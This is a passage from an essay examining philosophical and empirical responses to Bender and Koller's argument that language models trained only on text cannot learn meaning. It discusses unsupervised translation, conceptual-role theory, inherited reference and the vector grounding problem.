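The lost meaning, then, is the speaker's intent in a particular utterance. A model might know what every word of "have chewing gum?" means in Mandarin and still not know whose gum it is. The ceiling doesn't depend on how the model was trained. The same limit applied to the three of the six models that had learned from images as well as text, and it would apply to a person who saw only one subtitle. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context, and O reads all of it. So the result supports Bender and Koller's view that intent goes beyond the words, but it doesn't rule out learning what the words mean from a lot of connected text.

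### Matching without pairs

Bender and Koller wrote that it would seem to contradict their argument if a system learned to translate without seeing any translations and was as accurate as one that had seen them. Researchers have come close to this for single words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews the evidence. A program represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words with similar uses have similar lists. "Cat" is close to "dog" in English, just as "gato" is close to "perro" in Spanish. Lample and colleagues adjusted one language's lists until a second program could no longer distinguish them from the other language's, and then paired up the nearest words. For English–Spanish and English–Italian, the word-for-word translations matched or beat those of supervised methods. Artetxe and colleagues got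 results comparable to those of lightly supervised systems, even for languages as different as English and Finnish.

Translating words is much easier than translating whole texts, so this doesn't fully meet Bender and Koller's condition. They could also point out that translation connects form to form, so a system could match the Spanish word for "dog" to the English one without knowing what a dog is. That's a fair reply, but if it is right, unsupervised translation would never have contradicted them.

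Their example of a model with English text and unconnected photographs is closer to the real question, and later researchers tried something very similar. Schnaus and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp describe, measured how similar photographs of different kinds of things are, and did the same for the corresponding words. Photographs of cats look more like photographs of dogs than of trucks, and the words follow a similar pattern. The researchers then searched, without using any captions, for the pairing of words and kinds of photograph that made the two patterns agree best. Ten kinds of thing can be paired with their words in over 3.6 million ways. In a small test, the researchers checked every pairing and matched up to 100% of the words correctly. A more practical version correctly labelled 51.1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories,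 where guessing would get 10%.

Bender and Koller had asked for more than this, because their model had to answer questions about a photograph. Schnaus and colleagues only had to name the category, and they knew beforehand that each category had a matching word. Still, for these categories, a learner can connect text and photographs that have no links between them, which Bender and Koller's example assumes is impossible.

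A few known pairs also help. In another study in the review, a program had to match two new words to two new pictures, using only their similarities to the words and pictures in pairs it had been given. Guessing would be right half the time, but the program was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83.

Ramidi and Scharp quote the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who has a simple explanation for why this works. Words that people use together tend to refer to things that occur together in their experience. Someone who describes a hiking trip is likely to mention mountains, trails and camping, so text partly reflects how the world is arranged. This directly answers step 3. Ramidi and Scharp warn that part of the match may come from the methods, which tend to give very different data a similar structure. They also worry that all the data come from human beings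 on Earth. This second worry matters for whether the structure is universal, but it hardly matters for O, since A and B are human beings on Earth too.

Ramidi and Scharp imagine O with a camera. O could compare the structure of its pictures with the structure of the messages, find a way to align them, and eventually produce a picture of a coconut without ever having seen one. This suggests that data beyond text needn't be labeled with the words they correspond to. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about string predictors, because an octopus with a camera has more than form to learn from. Philosophers disagree about whether a structure that fits the world in this way amounts to meaning.

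### The Thai library

Bender told Gradient Dissent that a language model's position is easier to imagine if you think of a language you don't speak. She later developed this idea into a new thought experiment, which she included in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto. In the thought experiment, you are in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or non-Thai text. The question is whether you could learn Thai, and how.

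You might look for an illustrated encyclopedia, but those are gone. You could look for recurring sequences of letters and conclude that they are grammatical endings or little words like "of", which would teach you something about form. Or you might find a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. Bender concludes that only strategies that bring in external information work.

The library is in some ways a better example than the octopus, because readers can easily imagine being there and it doesn't depend on how anyone would respond to a bear attack. The visitor also has an advantage over a language model in already knowing a first language, as would the scholars who might decipher Harnad's dictionary. If even the visitor can't learn Thai, it's natural to conclude that a system that only predicts strings can't either.

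Michael agrees that some external information is necessary but disagrees about how much, and the library example supports Michael's position. A single familiar book could give the visitor enough of a toehold to start learning the whole language. The pictures and foreign words had to be removed because they would have made the task possible, and nobody removes them in this way from the text that real language models learn from. Even the cleaned library may contain a toehold. If a book has page numbers in Thai numerals, the visitor can learn to count in Thai by turning the pages.

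The visitor is also a person leafing through books. Nobody could compare the uses of a hundred thousand Thai words by hand and match them to words in another language, but unsupervised translation programs do roughly this. The visitor's failure would show how hard the task is for people. So the library example vividly restates step 3 for a learner with no grounding, but it doesn't answer the toehold argument. To answer it, Bender would need to show that a learner needs a lot of grounding, or that ordinary text can't supply the little it needs.

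## Whether meaning needs reference or intent: Piantadosi and Hill, and the philosophers

The toehold argument assumes step 1, that meaning relates form to something outside language, and is about how much of that relation a learner can get from text. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill, who worked at DeepMind, question step 1 itself. They argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, and that language models have probably learned many of these relations.

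### Justice, stamps and force

Piantadosi and Hill begin with words that mean something but don't seem to refer to anything. Nobody can point to justice or wit. There are no aphid-sized accordions and there could never be a perpetual motion machine, yet people understand both phrases. We can even reason that a King of San Francisco would presumably live in the Presidio. Two phrases can also refer to the same thing but differ in meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they were different objects.

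Concrete words such as "postage stamp" raise a similar problem. A stamp could be made of glass, or be larger than a house, or consist of pheromones if intelligent ants ran the post. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference can't determine the concept. Roughly, people call something a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The concept depends on payment, letters and delivery, and it changes when they do. For example, when credit cards appeared, people immediately knew they could buy stamps with them.

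The conclusion about reference is too strong. The example shows that knowing the word isn't a matter of having a list of stamps in mind. But the word could still have a definite reference, because facts nobody has considered might determine what counts as a stamp.

Philosophers call a concept's place in such a network its conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill take an example from the philosopher Ned Block:

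f = m · a

The equation F = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use it know very little about what forces and masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about it aren't meaningless.

If meaning works like this, what a system means depends on how its internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill infer that nobody can conclude anything about a system's meanings from its training data or architecture. This would block Bender and Koller's argument, which goes from what the data contain (step 2) to what the system fails to learn (step 4). But Piantadosi and Hill break their own rule when they accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, namely what a coconut looks like. The only reason to think so is that the octopus has learned only from messages.

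### Why text might reveal conceptual roles

On this account, text contains clues to conceptual roles because people's conceptual roles produced it. Similarly, a scientist can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement.

Piantadosi and Hill also cite a 1980 paper by Packard and colleagues, "Geometry from a Time Series". Suppose several quantities in a physical system affect each other, and you can measure only one of them, x. You group each measurement with two earlier ones, spaced a fixed time τ apart:

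(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ))

You then plot each group as a point in three dimensions. Over time the points trace a shape that, under the right conditions, has the same geometry as the motion of the whole system, apart from some stretching and bending. This works because the quantities you didn't measure affect how x changes. Text may be a similarly narrow record of how people think. Language is much messier than these systems, but the example shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can work out from limited data.

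But someone who recovers the shape from a column of numbers can't tell whether x was the temperature of a liquid or the population of a species.

Piantadosi and Hill treat it as an empirical question whether predicting text leads a model to conceptual roles, and they think the evidence so far supports a partial yes. Besides the colour and alignment experiments, they mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training included no zinc ions, but it often identifies where one belongs and positions the surrounding parts of the protein correctly.

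Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a conceptual role, relevant to some concepts and not others, much as colour is. "Water" already meant something before chemists discovered that it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched the concept. The octopus similarly has some parts of a concept and lacks others. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have human concepts in full, and they accept that models lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words.

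### What Bender and Koller actually assumed

Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent, so Piantadosi and Hill are wrong to say that the octopus test assumes that reference determines meaning. A speaker who describes a perpetual motion machine has an intent even though no such machine exists, so "justice" and the King of San Francisco are no problem for step 1. The mistake is easy to make because O's inability to tell a coconut from a mango is a failure of reference.

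A separate section on intention partly repairs this by distinguishing semantic from pragmatic intent. An utterance has semantic intent if it comes from an internal representation of what it means. Piantadosi and Hill have argued that models' internal states have conceptual roles, so they conclude that models' utterances have semantic intent. Pragmatic intent concerns what a speaker might achieve by saying something. On this, they think large models probably do some implicit planning, and they cite evidence that models keep track of objects and situations through a text.

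The semantic half assumes the conceptual-role theory, so it is no help to someone who doubts that theory. Bender and Koller's definition is closer to the pragmatic kind. The evidence for that kind is thin, because keeping track of a situation isn't the same as wanting to change it. The section also answers a slightly different question from Bender and Koller's, which was whether O can learn what A and B intend. O might learn that without intending anything itself, just as a detective can work out what a burglar wanted without wanting it.

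Piantadosi and Hill don't appear to have received a direct reply from Bender or Koller, whose 2020 paper had already rejected the idea that a network's internal representations are meanings. Bender and Koller wrote that these representations aren't standing meanings, because they lack interpretations, and aren't communicative intents, because they aren't enough to build a coconut catapult. The first argument assumes that meanings need an interpretation, which conceptual-role theorists deny.

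### One structure, many interpretations

Two philosophers, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), later argued for that assumption in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They test the conceptual-role theory on "and", the kind of word that suits it best. They grant that a model uses "and" correctly, treating "A and B" as true exactly when A and B are both true. But an electrical component called an AND gate follows the same pattern with voltage, since its output is high exactly when both inputs are high. Nothing in the pattern makes it about truth rather than voltage. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if the statements on either side of it already express something true or false.

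The equation f = m · a has the same problem. Voltage equals current times resistance, so an equation of the same form describes an electrical circuit.

A conceptual-role theorist can reply that concepts belong to a huge network, and that far fewer things fit the whole network than one small part of it. This helps, but perhaps not enough. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that a purely structural description fits any collection with enough members, if we can freely choose which relations between the members to count. Something else has to narrow the choice, such as a preference for natural relations or a causal connection to particular things. The same problem arises for the claim that a language model's words have meaning because their arrangement matches the arrangement of photographs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise it against Søgaard, who argues that models represent meanings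 because the structure of their vectors, the lists of numbers they work with, closely matches that of perceptual and physical spaces.

The objection applies to people as much as to machines, because if relations between concepts can't settle what the concepts are about, human concepts need something more too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think speakers' intentions settle what words are about. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that she said something false, so what she meant by "bat" depended on what she had in mind.

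They argue that models have no such intentions, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the vector that enters the network. Later layers adjust it to fit the context, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a text about caves and a text about cricket. Their other reasons, such as that models are trained only to predict text, don't depend on this mistake.

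### Learning a name from a page

The opposite response to Bender and Koller is that meaning does need reference, and that models' words refer because people's words do. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen proposed this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from it. Lucy first hears of Peano when she reads on an unreliable mathematics website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, the Italian mathematician, even though she has never met him, couldn't pick him out, and is wrong in the only thing she believes about him.

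The explanation comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Parents name a baby, and the name passes from person to person until it reaches someone like Lucy. She can refer to Peano because this chain leads back to him, whatever she knows about him. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a language model's inputs are likewise "not just forms, but forms with particular histories of meaningful use". If so, step 2 is true but misleading, because describing the data as form leaves out where the form came from.

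Kripke added the condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as whoever they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't talking about the emperor when you call the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention would have to be very slight, and they leave open whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models can't.

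Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model can refer to things by name without intending to use the name as others have. The intention matters because it keeps people's use of a name in line with earlier use. People need it only when they first learn the name, and after that it is enough that they don't decide to use the name differently. Training serves the same purpose in a model by making it use words as its texts do. Koch extends the argument to words that people can introduce with samples and then pass on like names, such as "tiger", "gold" and "money", and it should also apply to "coconut".

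The philosopher Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. Some of those texts record people describing a beach ball in front of them, apologizing or giving warnings, and a model without perception or intentions can't do these things. Green's standard seems too strict, since Lucy refers to Peano even though she can't do most of what his friends did with his name.

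Green prefers a simpler argument. An English speaker can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this a phatic act. "Mbwa" still refers to dogs, and the speaker may have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar would have played no part in producing the shapes. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. The argument covers words like "every" as well as names.

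If either of them is right, O's "coconut" refers to coconuts even though O couldn't pick one out. That contradicts Bender and Koller's comment that only A gave O's messages meaning, but not step 4, which is about what O has learned. The English speaker hasn't learned what "Mbwa anabweka" means, and O might be in the same position with English.

### New names

A model can inherit reference only if someone has already used the word to refer. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the idea that a model is like a library or a photocopier, with no beliefs or intentions of its own. If a page of a Shakespeare biography flies into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. New sentences can inherit their meaning too. A program that swaps the names in existing sentences might produce "Plato was born in 1564",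 which is false but still meaningful because the program keeps the structure of a sentence that somebody wrote.

They then raise a problem for this idea, which is that models can also invent names for new things. If O designed its own catapult and called it Gertrude, nobody on the cable would have used "Gertrude" for that catapult before, so the name would have no reference to inherit. What the name refers to would be easy to explain if O intended it for the catapult. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't have to be conscious or intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald argue that, if this view is right, there is evidence that language models have intentions.

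Bender is unlikely to accept this, since in her account A attributes intentions to O that it doesn't have. An interpretationist would say that A is mistaken only if these intentions explain O's behaviour badly. Whether O has intentions would then depend on how it behaves in a long conversation.

### The vector grounding problem

Even if a model's words refer, its internal states might not be about anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt Harnad's symbol grounding problem to networks that compute with vectors. They agree with Bender and Koller that links between words aren't enough for grounding, except perhaps for logical words like "and". They argue that linking word vectors to picture vectors isn't enough either, because it only connects internal states to each other. On their view, a model might solve the problem without a camera, and adding one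 wouldn't be enough by itself.

They take two conditions from philosophical theories of how brains represent things. First, an internal state must carry information about something, as smoke does about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, a history of selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they did. When one of them fires at an edge that isn't there, as in some optical illusions, we can call this an error only because its function is to detect edges. Some theories also require the states to resemble the structure of what they represent, but only alongside conditions about causes or history.

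Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote their training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on other people in the same way. Post-training is the clearest case for the second condition. When people prefer true answers to false ones, training strengthens the internal states that help the model produce true answers. But models trained only to predict strings have no post-training, so Bender and Koller's argument depends on whether pre-training can do the same.

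Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can in some limited domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states recorded which squares held the current player's pieces, which held the opponent's and which were empty. When they changed the record of a piece from one player's to the other's, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Training presumably favoured these states because keeping track of the board improved its predictions.

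Like the Karel experiment, this is good evidence that a string predictor can track something its data never show directly. It is less clear whether the model's states are about a board, because in Othello the list of moves completely determines the position. Bender and Koller could say that the model has found an efficient way to summarize the transcript. Conversations about coconuts, unlike Othello transcripts, don't completely determine the facts they describe.

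### Cases where the two responses disagree

Step 1 combines the idea that meaning connects language to something outside it with the idea that speakers' own intentions make the connection. Piantadosi and Hill reject the first idea for many concepts. Mandelkern, Linzen and Koch keep it, but think a community can make the connection for a user who knows almost nothing about the thing. So the two responses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

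Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained one. Its internal states would relate to each other in the same way, so if conceptual roles are all that matter, it would have the same concepts. But it has no history with anyone's words from which to inherit reference, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say its states aren't about anything. Lederman and Mahowald describe the reverse case, a program that copies single words at random from its training text. When it produces "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, but the program has no network of concepts.

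An ordinary language model has both the relations and the history, so a theory could combine them. Conceptual roles would explain what the model can do with a word, and history would explain what the word refers to. The theory would still have to explain how a reference borrowed from other people becomes part of what the model itself has learned. Because Peano died in 1932, Lucy will mostly find more words if she tries to learn more about him, much as O can only get more messages. But Lucy has some experience of what a person is, which O lacks.
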